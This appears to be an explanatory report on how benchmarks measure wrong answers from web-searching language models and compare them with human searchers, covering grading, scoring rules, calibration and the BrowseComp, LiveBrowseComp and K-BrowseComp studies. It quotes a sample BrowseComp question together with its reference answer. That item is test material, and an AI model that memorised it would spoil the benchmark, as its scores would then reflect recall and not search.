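# Measuring hallucination in web-browsing language models against human baselines

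## How a browsing benchmark counts a wrong answer

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model usually answers factual questions fluently, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call these hallucinations. Many current models can also search the web before they answer, which reduces false answers but does not eliminate them.

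A browsing benchmark measures how often a language model gives wrong answers when it can search the web. Its makers write questions whose answers can be found online, record the answer they consider correct for each (the reference answer), and count how often the model's answer fails to match. Some also put the same questions to people. The results those people get, with the tools and time they had, form the human baseline, which shows whether the model errs more or less often than a person doing the same search. The comparison depends heavily on which answers count as wrong and what total they are divided by.

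### The agent and its questions

A browsing agent is a model that answers questions by searching the web. Given a question, it writes a search query. A search tool returns a handful of pages or extracts, and the model reads them, then either writes another query or answers.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same search tools over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that no model had a better search engine than another. Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and got 70% right, while the older GPT-4.1 made about nine and got 35% right. With a cruder keyword search, GPT-5 got 56% right. A model's error rate therefore depends partly on its search engine.

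The questions came from BrowseComp, an earlier set of 1,266 deliberately hard questions. Such questions combine several conditions, for example that a person was born in a certain port, played for a certain club and later stood for parliament. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FineVerify*, a wrong candidate often meets some of the conditions and fails others. This makes it plausible enough to submit. The answer itself has to be easy to mark. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same family, required a single short answer that is unique, does not change over time and is supported by public web evidence.

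### The second model that does the marking

Even a short answer can be written in several ways. "12 March 1931" and "March 12th, 1931" are the same date, but a program that checks for a character-by-character match with the reference answer would mark one of them wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that exact matching and word-overlap scores miss many correct answers from language models. Benchmark makers therefore use a second language model as a grader. It receives the question, the agent's answer and the reference answer, and usually labels the agent's answer "correct" or "incorrect". Sometimes there is a third label for responses that give no definite answer.

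The graders do well on short factual answers. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 graded examples by hand and disagreed with their grader once. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders running on two different models gave the same label to 98.2% of 4,160 responses. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because two graders can make the same mistake.

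Graders do worse on harder material, and their errors need not cancel out. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that the raters accepted, often because the answer was accurate but underspecified, and in only 0.9% did it accept one that they rejected. As a result, the grader marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, over a third more than the 28.0% marked incorrect by the raters.

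The general relation is simple. If *a* is the true accuracy, *f* the chance that the grader fails a correct answer and *g* the chance that it passes an incorrect one, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

In the legal example, *f* is 15% and *g* is about 3%. As agents improve, *f* matters more because more correct answers can be marked wrong and there are fewer real errors. Long answers are even harder to grade. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that their two automatic checks of roughly 200-word responses matched human judgment 79% and 88% of the time.

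Reference answers can also be wrong, and studies of grader agreement mostly cannot detect this. If a grader marks a right answer as wrong because the reference is wrong, a person checking against the same reference will agree with the grader. Zhao and colleagues audited 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions and found errors in ten. Some reference answers did not meet a condition in the question, and some questions had more than one fully supported answer. That 5% error rate is ten times the rate the same researchers found for their grader. On a benchmark with that many faults, if an agent has 8% of its answers marked wrong, errors in the answer key could account for more than half of them.

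Flaws in the grading may raise a thorough agent's error rate more than a careless one's. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, with web access, ChatGPT agent got 7.9% of answers wrong on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, while the earlier o3 got 4.6% wrong. Staff looked into the gap by hand and found cases where ChatGPT agent's deeper research had turned up possible flaws in the grading, such as errors in Wikipedia, that o3 had not noticed. OpenAI did not say how much of the gap these cases explained.

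Grading without a reference answer does not solve the problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* finds that graders without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

### Three outcomes, several denominators

Suppose a benchmark has *N* questions. The solver, human or model, gets *C* of them correct. On *W* it gives a definite answer that does not match the reference: a wrong answer. On the remaining *A* it gives no answer, because it gives up, runs out of time or says it does not know. So N = C + W + A, and the common measures follow:

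- accuracy = C / N
- wrong share = W / N
- error rate when answering = W / (C + W)

Wrong share is the chance that a question put to the solver comes back with a false answer. Error rate when answering is the chance that an answer, once given, is false. The two can rank solvers in opposite order, as in this invented case of 100 questions:

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 18 |
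| Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| No answer | 20 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 18% |
| Wrong share | 20% | 12% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 40% |

Solver B is more reliable than Solver A by wrong share but less reliable by error rate when answering. B gives fewer false answers only because it answers few questions, and a larger fraction of its answers are wrong. This matters for human baselines because people who give up on most of a hard set will look careful by wrong share, regardless of how accurate their submitted answers are.

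*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses another denominator. It reports a closed-book test (one with no search tools) of 6,000 questions and defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. This measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one anyway. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so its wrong share was about 49% (81% of the 61% of questions it did not get right). Solver A above has a hallucination rate of 50%, and Solver B about 15%.

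The ranking of real models can also change when wrong answers are counted separately from unanswered questions. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong.

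### Wrong, or unsupported

All of these formulas treat a hallucination as a wrong answer. Much of the literature instead uses the word for a claim that the available evidence does not support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, takes this second view and describes the failure as a model filling a gap from memory and presenting the result as though it came from evidence. A statement is grounded if the source that the model cites or retrieved supports it, but a grounded statement can still be wrong, and a correct one can lack support.

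Suppose a benchmark asks what year a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932. One agent answers 1932 but cites a page about the bridge's engineer that never mentions the opening. The agent either learned the date in training or guessed it, but a short-answer benchmark still scores the answer as correct. A second agent answers 1931, which is wrong but fully supported by the local history site it cites.

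Hintsanen's experiment contains something close to the second case. In ten test items, two sources contradicted each other and the proper response was to abstain. An automatic filter was supposed to block poorly supported answers. It judged support by whether the model repeated itself across several tries, gave similar responses to a reworded question, and used words from the supplied text. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, the filter let through answers on 70% of these items. The model had picked one source and stuck to it, so its answers scored well on all three measures. Ten items is a small sample, but the mechanism is easy to follow and does not obviously depend on the model's age.

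*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses the document labels in BrowseComp-Plus to separate wrong answers where the agent had already retrieved a document sufficient to derive the right answer from those where it had not. Each counts as one wrong answer in the score, but in the first case the agent failed to use evidence it already had, which a better search engine would not fix.

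Short-answer benchmarks mostly don't check grounding, because a grader can mark a single name or date without opening a source. Some benchmarks for longer answers split the text into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and check them against the cited pages.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention both definitions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's blog post, but they don't need to choose between them because their theory assumes error-free training text. Under that assumption, a false statement cannot be grounded in the text. Web pages can contain errors, so a false statement can be grounded in one.

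### Stated confidence and calibration error

Many benchmarks ask the agent for a confidence as well as an answer. The prompt that Chen and colleagues took over from BrowseComp requests a percentage. Calibration error then measures how far the stated confidences lie from the facts. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Within each bin *b* the evaluator takes the average stated confidence and the fraction of answers that were right, and finds the gap between them. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers *n_b* in each bin out of *n* in total:

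calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |fraction right in b − average confidence in b|

An agent that gives ten answers might state 90% confidence on six of them and get three right, a gap of 40 points. On the other four, it might state 50% confidence and get two right, a gap of zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 points.

Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. With the better search tool in BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were almost level on accuracy, at 35% and 36%, but their calibration errors were 55% and 13%. A user of Opus 4 therefore had some warning of which answers to doubt. Better search does not always reduce calibration error. It raised o3's accuracy from 49% to 63%, but calibration error also rose, from 13% to 17%.

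But a model can hallucinate often and still have a low calibration error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which develops the earlier argument, gives the two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

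### Making wrong answers cost something

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. The obvious fix is to penalize wrong answers by scoring +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −*k* for a wrong answer, where *k* is the number of correct answers needed to offset one error.

Suppose a solver believes its candidate answer is right with probability *p*. Answering brings an expected score of

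p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

and staying silent brings 0. Answering pays when p − k(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives p(1 + k) > k, so the threshold is

p > k / (1 + k)

The solver should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k = 1, more than 75% sure if k = 3, and more than 90% sure if k = 9. With k = 0, which is plain accuracy, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. Several exams for people have penalized wrong answers in this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

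The same algebra applies to a whole test, where the total score, C − kW, is positive only if the error rate when answering is below 1/(1 + k). Solver A in the example has an error rate of 25%, so its score is positive as long as k is under 3. Solver B, at 40%, has a negative score once k passes 1.5. B overtakes A when k exceeds 5.25, but both scores are then far below zero, so a solver that never answered would beat them.

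A model can rank highly under penalty scoring by abstaining, which is a real weakness. Jackson and colleagues use k = 1, and only three of the 36 models they tested scored above zero. They acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions, but a penalty score should still be reported with accuracy.

### The case that benchmarks teach models to guess

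Kalai and colleagues used this arithmetic in 2025 to explain why hallucination persists. Their explanation covers both training and testing. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training ought to teach the model to say it does not know.

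In their view, the way benchmarks are scored works against that lesson. If two models have identical knowledge but one admits uncertainty while the other always guesses, the guesser gets the higher accuracy score, because some guesses are right and admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so they end up selecting for guessing. The researchers found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the better expected score whenever the search doesn't turn up a clear answer. They propose stating the penalty in the question and instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a given threshold. They would do this in the main benchmarks instead of adding special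 hallucination tests that few people look at.

The 2026 paper tests part of this by having four leading models answer the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two responses, and abstains if they disagree. When the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. GPT-5 dropped from 49% to 42% correct, though its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated the scoring rule, an adjusted safeguard that chose the better response if wrong answers carried no penalty improved the score at every penalty tried.

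The same paper reruns the small-model comparison. By default, GPT-5-mini left 63% of questions unanswered and trailed o4-mini on accuracy, 16.0% to 20.6%. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it left 1.5% unanswered and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had trailed because it was less willing to guess, not because it knew less.

Arithmetic shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, and the experiment confirms it. It is less certain that this is why models still hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another source of this behaviour. Developers train models on human ratings of their responses, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure whether or not any benchmark rewards it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also lists training on human approval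 as a separate cause, alongside a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI disputes that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a model can always decline to answer.

GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strong version of the argument. OpenAI released the model, which declines to answer most SimpleQA questions, when nearly all the leading benchmarks penalized declining, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to score well on them. Stating the scoring rule did not make the models careful either. Under stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Training on questions of this kind may improve them, but the experiment did not test that.

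Kalai and colleagues also concede in the 2026 paper that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that behaves well when it is told the penalty for an error may still guess when the user doesn't state one.

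## BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, where most people give up

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic still publish scores on it for new models. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easier to confirm. One question, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. No obvious search leads to the answer, "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread", but someone who already has the title can look up the authors and check each clue.

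Chen and colleagues measured this gap while building BrowseComp-Plus, their version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. GPT-4.1 got 4% of the questions right with no documents, 15% with keyword search, 35% with the better search tool, and 93% when given all the supporting documents. Most of the difficulty is in finding the evidence, and even an old model can usually answer correctly once it has it.

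Confirming an answer still takes time. Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking 1,005 of the questions, starting from the reference answer and a list of web pages that o3 had proposed as evidence. That is about 24 minutes per question, although that includes the time spent marking the passages that supported each clue. They rejected 175 questions, most often because they could not find enough evidence for the answer.

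### The latest scores

The strongest models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. With 1,266 questions, the margin of error for scores near 91% is about 1.6 points either way, so the top three are too close to rank.

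The set-up can affect a score more than the model does. According to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents worked together. OpenAI's figures are each model's best result at any effort setting, and customers may not use the setting that produced it.

These scores are all accuracies, which count wrong answers and missing answers alike, so GPT-6 Astra may have answered up to 8.5% of the questions wrongly. Some of that 8.5% may come from faulty reference answers, since the faulty questions that Zhao and colleagues found in BrowseComp-Plus had all passed the students' check.

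### What people managed in two hours

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, introduced a newer benchmark and reports how people did on both it and BrowseComp. The annotators had not written any of the questions. Each worked on questions from both benchmarks using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took similar time on the two sets.

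This baseline measures how often a paid generalist can find an obscure fact by searching alone for a long time. It does not show how well a specialist librarian or someone who knows the subject would do. The paper reports paying annotators about $9.60 an hour. Question writers needed a degree and had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions before starting, but the paper does not say whether the people in the human test passed the same screening. If they did, the 30% leaves out the weakest searchers. Two hours is also much longer than most people would spend on a search, and longer than VeriWeb and MERRIN allow. The time limit largely determines the human score.

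The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many questions they tried. If they made 100 attempts on each benchmark, the margin of error would be about nine points either way, so the benchmarks could differ in difficulty despite their near-equal solve rates.

A more serious gap for measuring hallucination is that the researchers count questions only as solved or unsolved, so an unsolved question may have been either abandoned or answered wrongly. People solved 30 of every 100 BrowseComp questions. If they abandoned the other 70, their error rate when answering was zero. If they answered ten wrongly and abandoned 60, it was 25%, and if they answered all 70 wrongly, it was 70%. The two-hour rule suggests that people abandoned many questions, but the published figures fit any of these cases, so we can't use them to tell whether people give false answers less often than agents do.

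People could also stop without answering, but when an agent in the study reached 250 steps or filled its memory for the task (256,000 tokens), the software told it to give a final answer from whatever it had found. The grader marked a response with no definite answer as incorrect, so the agents' scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones either. Even if both counts were published, the agents would probably look more prone to error, because the procedure pushed them to guess. K-BrowseComp allows a closer comparison, because people and a model answered the same sixty questions.

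### What a fixed collection adds

People and agents who search the live web on different days face slightly different tests. Pages appear, change and vanish, and search companies don't disclose how they rank results or when they change the method. Answers can also leak onto the web. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, another hard benchmark, had turned up on a single website, Hugging Face. An agent's score could therefore rise between two runs even if the agent hasn't changed.

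BrowseComp-Plus removes this source of variation. For each question, o3 received the reference answer and looked for pages that supported each clue, and the students then checked or replaced those pages. To supply distracting pages, GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers added the pages that Google returned. The final 830 questions average about six supporting documents and 76 distractors each. Anyone can repeat an experiment on the same 100,195 documents with the same search tool, or change one part and keep the rest the same. *CAFE* (2026), which tests a method of training search agents, gives this control as the reason for using a fixed collection.

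With a good search tool, the collection is easier to search than the web. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 search the web through Google's search service, it scored 60%, ten points below its score with the better tool on the fixed collection. A BrowseComp-Plus score is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same agent errs online. The choice of questions may also favour some models, because Chen and colleagues kept a question only if o3 proposed usable evidence for it or the students could fill the gaps.

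Chen and colleagues also tested whether a larger collection would change their results. They added general web pages to bring the total to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times the original number. With the better search tool, two weak models that had both scored 10.4% fell to 7.1% and 8.3%. With keyword search, both improved by one or two points. They concluded that the smaller collection was adequate for comparing systems, but they did not run GPT-5 or any other strong agent on the larger one. *CORE* (2026) uses a still larger collection, running BrowseComp-Plus questions over about 553 million documents.

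### Agents that already know the answer

A fixed collection controls what an agent can find, but not what it knew beforehand. The LiveBrowseComp researchers suspected that agents were often recalling an answer from training and using the web to confirm it, and they tested this in three ways.

They first had six models answer without search tools, with an instruction to make their best guess when uncertain. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chinese-language counterpart, whose questions *MARINE* (2025) describes as also taking several steps of searching and reasoning. Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of those without searching. The average across the six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

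DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered with its reasoning mode off, while several of the other models could reason at length before answering, so its score may understate its knowledge.

These are also pass@4 scores, which are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. The model tries each question four times, and the question counts as solved if any of the four answers is right. If every attempt on every question had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

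pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

and a pass@4 of 44.5% would mean that a single attempt succeeded only about 14% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, so that is only an illustration. A model that solved exactly the same questions on every attempt would have a single-attempt rate of 44.5%. One that succeeded once in four tries on each solved question would have a rate of 11%.

For the same reason, subtracting pass@4 from 100% does not give an error rate. Under pass@4, a model that answers a question correctly once and wrongly three times gets full credit, but a user normally sees one answer and has no reference answer to check it against. With search, MiniMax M2.5 reached a pass@4 of 73.0% on BrowseComp but averaged 60.4% over four separate attempts. The average is the better figure to compare with a person who tries each question once.

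Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on BrowseComp-Plus. Without documents, GPT-5 got 26% right and o3 got 20%, while no other model they tried got above 8%. They suggest that those two may have been trained on BrowseComp. The LiveBrowseComp paper argues that a large model doesn't need to have seen the questions, because it will have absorbed many of the underlying facts from the web. Either way, the model starts with an advantage over the human searcher.

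The advantage is especially large on BrowseComp because a person must discover a candidate answer before confirming it. An agent that remembers the candidate can skip the discovery, which defeats most people. The agent's score then measures some mixture of searching and recall, rather than searching alone as the human score does. The agent's measured error rate will also be too low for users who ask about something absent from its training data.

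In the second test, the agents could search only a version of the BrowseComp-Plus collection with every supporting document removed. Their average pass@4 fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 solved 8.0% of the questions, compared with 44.5% from memory alone, and Kimi K2.6 solved 2.3%, compared with 25.5%. The researchers conclude that fruitless searching leads agents away from correct answers they could have given from memory, and that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when search finds no support for it.

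That conclusion is only partly convincing. The remaining documents included the distractors, which the makers of the collection had chosen because they looked relevant, so the search was harder than an ordinary failed search. The instructions also differed, since the closed-book prompt told models to guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and note uncertainty. An agent that finds no support and says so would lose the point, even though many users would prefer that response to an unsupported guess. Because the score treats wrong answers and missing answers alike, the 20-point drop could reflect more false answers, more caution or both.

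The third test traced the source of the information in the agents' search queries. More than half of all queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% later in the search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a press account of the study, puts the later share at 70 to 80%. When agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time.

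Searching from one's own guesses can be reasonable, since a person who suspects an answer would also search for it. The low use of evidence is more worrying, although how low it is depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues instead counted citations in final responses, and found that most of the models they tested cited between 55% and 79% of the supporting documents they had retrieved. The models were different, and an agent may return to a document after more than three rounds. It may also cite a page that had little influence on its answer.

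### Questions from the last ninety days

LiveBrowseComp is designed to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. The facts come from six regularly updated sources covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Developers may add major news to a model soon after it happens, so the researchers also favoured obscure facts. They cut 459,000 news articles to about a thousand, and favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. They also dropped facts that might change, such as league standings.

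Annotators then wrote questions around the surviving facts. One question started from an eight-minute March 2026 film called "Where do I go from Here?". It describes two production companies, one named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero, and an artist who both directs and stars. The answer was not allowed to appear in the first three pages of search results for the question text.

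Each question then had to pass three checks by people who had not written it:

- **A correct and unique answer.** Verifiers opened every cited page. They also collected candidate answers from four models, which attempted each question eight times, and rejected the question if any other candidate met all its conditions.
- **Sufficient difficulty.** Three people tried to solve the question by web search. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped it.
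- **Dependence on recent facts.** Verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and rejected the question if they found substitutes for all of it.

The search for rival answers addresses a fault that Zhao and colleagues found in BrowseComp-Plus, where some questions had more than one supported answer. The difficulty check removes every question that any one of three people could solve quickly. The 31% human solve rate is partly a result of that filter, so it is a poor guide to how people do on ordinary research questions.

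Without search tools, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. With search, all eleven models in the main test did worse than on BrowseComp. This selection uses average scores over four attempts:

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| People, at least two hours before giving up | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
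| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Average of all eleven models | 64.4% | 35.9% |

The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but their scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, and nine of the eleven models lost at least 25. On average, the share of questions the agents failed to answer correctly rose from 36% to 64%.

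The change is largest when the agents are compared with people. On BrowseComp, all eleven agents beat the human solve rate by 21 to 47 points. On LiveBrowseComp, three scored slightly below the human rate, and the best beat it by 12 points. If the two sets are equally hard to search, most of the agents' apparent advantage on BrowseComp came from what they had learned in training. The comparison included none of the models in the September 2026 announcement, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

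Memory may not explain the whole drop. All the agents used the same commercial search service, and the researchers acknowledge that its coverage could affect the scores. A search index is likely to miss new and obscure pages. People may have had better ways to reach them, such as browsing a film or vulnerability database directly, so their steady solve rate does not rule out a problem with the agents' search tool.

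The evidence that LiveBrowseComp reorders models is weaker. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH scores, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp (1 would mean identical rankings). With eleven models, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Much of the difference also comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92, so BrowseComp still predicts the order of the other ten quite well.

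LiveBrowseComp's protection against models answering from memory is also temporary, because its facts were new in spring 2026 and models trained later may have learned them. Replacing the questions by hand takes a lot of work, since each one needs a writer and several independent checkers. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates the process. One agent collects fresh facts from the web and drafts questions, and another filters out facts that are poorly sourced or too widely known. The first set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and new facts can replace those that become familiar. A human baseline is harder to update because people would have to spend hours on each new set.

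## K-BrowseComp, where people and a model answered the same sixty questions

*K-BrowseComp*, which came out in June 2026, fills the main gap in LiveBrowseComp's human baseline. It reports people's wrong answers separately from the questions they left unanswered, and gives the same counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

### Two sets of questions

The main set contains 300 questions that Korean speakers wrote by hand. One asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection and identifies the poet only through question 29 of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The solver has to find the exam, then the poet, then the right book, then its table of contents. Every question requires at least four such steps or an answer that meets at least four separate conditions.

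The researchers did not let the writers use language models to draft questions, but encouraged them to try their drafts on models with web access to see whether the questions were hard enough. When a model later gave a definite answer that differed from the reference answer, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was also plausible.

The researchers selected another 100 questions from 268 candidates written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave it a Korean web page and had it work backwards from a fact on the page to a question that did not name the page's main subject. They discarded a draft if a few direct searches turned up the answer, or if a model given the full page could not find it. They then gave each remaining question to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash with web search, and kept it only if both failed, counting declining to answer as a failure.

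Each model had one attempt per question and up to ten searches, all through the same search service. These are some of the results:

| | Accuracy, human-written | Calibration error, human-written | Accuracy, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3% | 23.7% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE | 10.3% | 24.1% | 13% |
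| HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | 2.3% | 77.4% | 2% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stated confidence better predicted whether its answer was right than GPT-5.5's did. The last two models in the table are Korean, and no Korean model scored above 10.3% on the human-written set.

A calibration error does not normally show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, but HyperCLOVA X was right so rarely that its confidence could hardly have been too low. Its accuracy and calibration error together imply that its average recorded confidence was at least 75%.

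### The human test

The researchers drew 30 questions from each set and divided the 60 among four native Korean speakers. Each question went to one person, who had a single attempt of up to 30 minutes. Participants could use any ordinary search engine and any public web page, but not ChatGPT or any other language-model assistant. They could submit one answer or leave the question blank. The researchers reused GPT-5.5's answers from the main test.

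| | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 26 |
| Wrong | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 15.0% | 43.3% |
| Wrong share | 11.7% | 40.0% |
| Error rate when answering | 43.8% | 48.0% |

GPT-5.5 got almost three times as many questions right as people did, and more than three times as many wrong, largely because it answered 50 of the 60 questions while people answered 16.

The four participants gave wrong answers to about one in nine questions, compared with two in five for GPT-5.5. The 95% intervals are roughly 6 to 22% for people and 29 to 53% for GPT-5.5, so the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The participants left most of the questions unanswered.

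People and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference in error rate on the questions they answered. People got 7 of their 16 answers wrong (44%, with an interval of about 23 to 67%), and GPT-5.5 got 24 of its 50 wrong (48%, about 35 to 61%). The true gap could be as much as 29 points in people's favour or 22 points in the model's.

The third comparison uses penalty scoring. With a penalty of *k* for each wrong answer, the totals are

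people: 9 − 7k

GPT-5.5: 26 − 24k

GPT-5.5 and people tie with two points each at k = 1, when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. GPT-5.5 gave 34 more answers than people did, 17 right and 17 wrong, so the extra answers cancel out. GPT-5.5 leads if k is lower, and people lead if it is higher.

People's lead over GPT-5.5 matters little in practice, though. GPT-5.5's total falls below zero once the penalty k passes 1.08, and people's does once k passes 1.29. Above 1.29, a solver that left all sixty questions blank would beat both. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that retrieve documents before answering, uses k = 4. One error then cancels four correct answers, so a solver should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. With k = 4, people would score −19 and GPT-5.5 would score −70, so neither was accurate enough for work where errors matter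 that much.

The gap looks widest by the "hallucination rate" that Jackson and colleagues use. That rate is 14% for people (7 of the 51 questions they did not get right) and 71% for GPT-5.5 (24 of 34). But people and GPT-5.5 would tie on Jackson and colleagues' main index, where k = 1.

### Weak points in the comparison

People gave only sixteen answers, nine of them correct. If one of those nine had been wrong, their error rate when answering would have been 50%, higher than GPT-5.5's. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in the table, a study would need about 2,150 answers from people and as many from the model. People who answered as rarely as these four did would have to attempt about 8,000 questions to give that many.

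The intervals also treat the 16 answers as independent, although they came from only four people, who attempted 15 questions each on average. One participant who guessed often could have made most of the seven errors. Because no two people attempted the same question, differences between people can't be separated from differences between questions.

The mix of questions matters even more. The machine-written half consists entirely of questions that two other models had failed, one of them a smaller OpenAI model. People got eight of those 30 questions right but only one of the 30 human-written ones, while GPT-5.5 got 11 and 15 right. On the human-written half, at most 50% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were wrong. If people gave even two wrong answers on that half, at least 67% of theirs were wrong. The near-tie over all sixty questions may therefore combine a lead for the model on the human-written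 half with a lead for people on the machine-written half. Even the human-written half is probably somewhat harder for models than a neutral sample would be, because writers could test their drafts on models.

The sixty questions drawn may have favoured GPT-5.5, however. At its average accuracy on the full sets, it would have got 21 or 22 right instead of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had got that many right and still left ten blank, about 57% of its answers would have been wrong.

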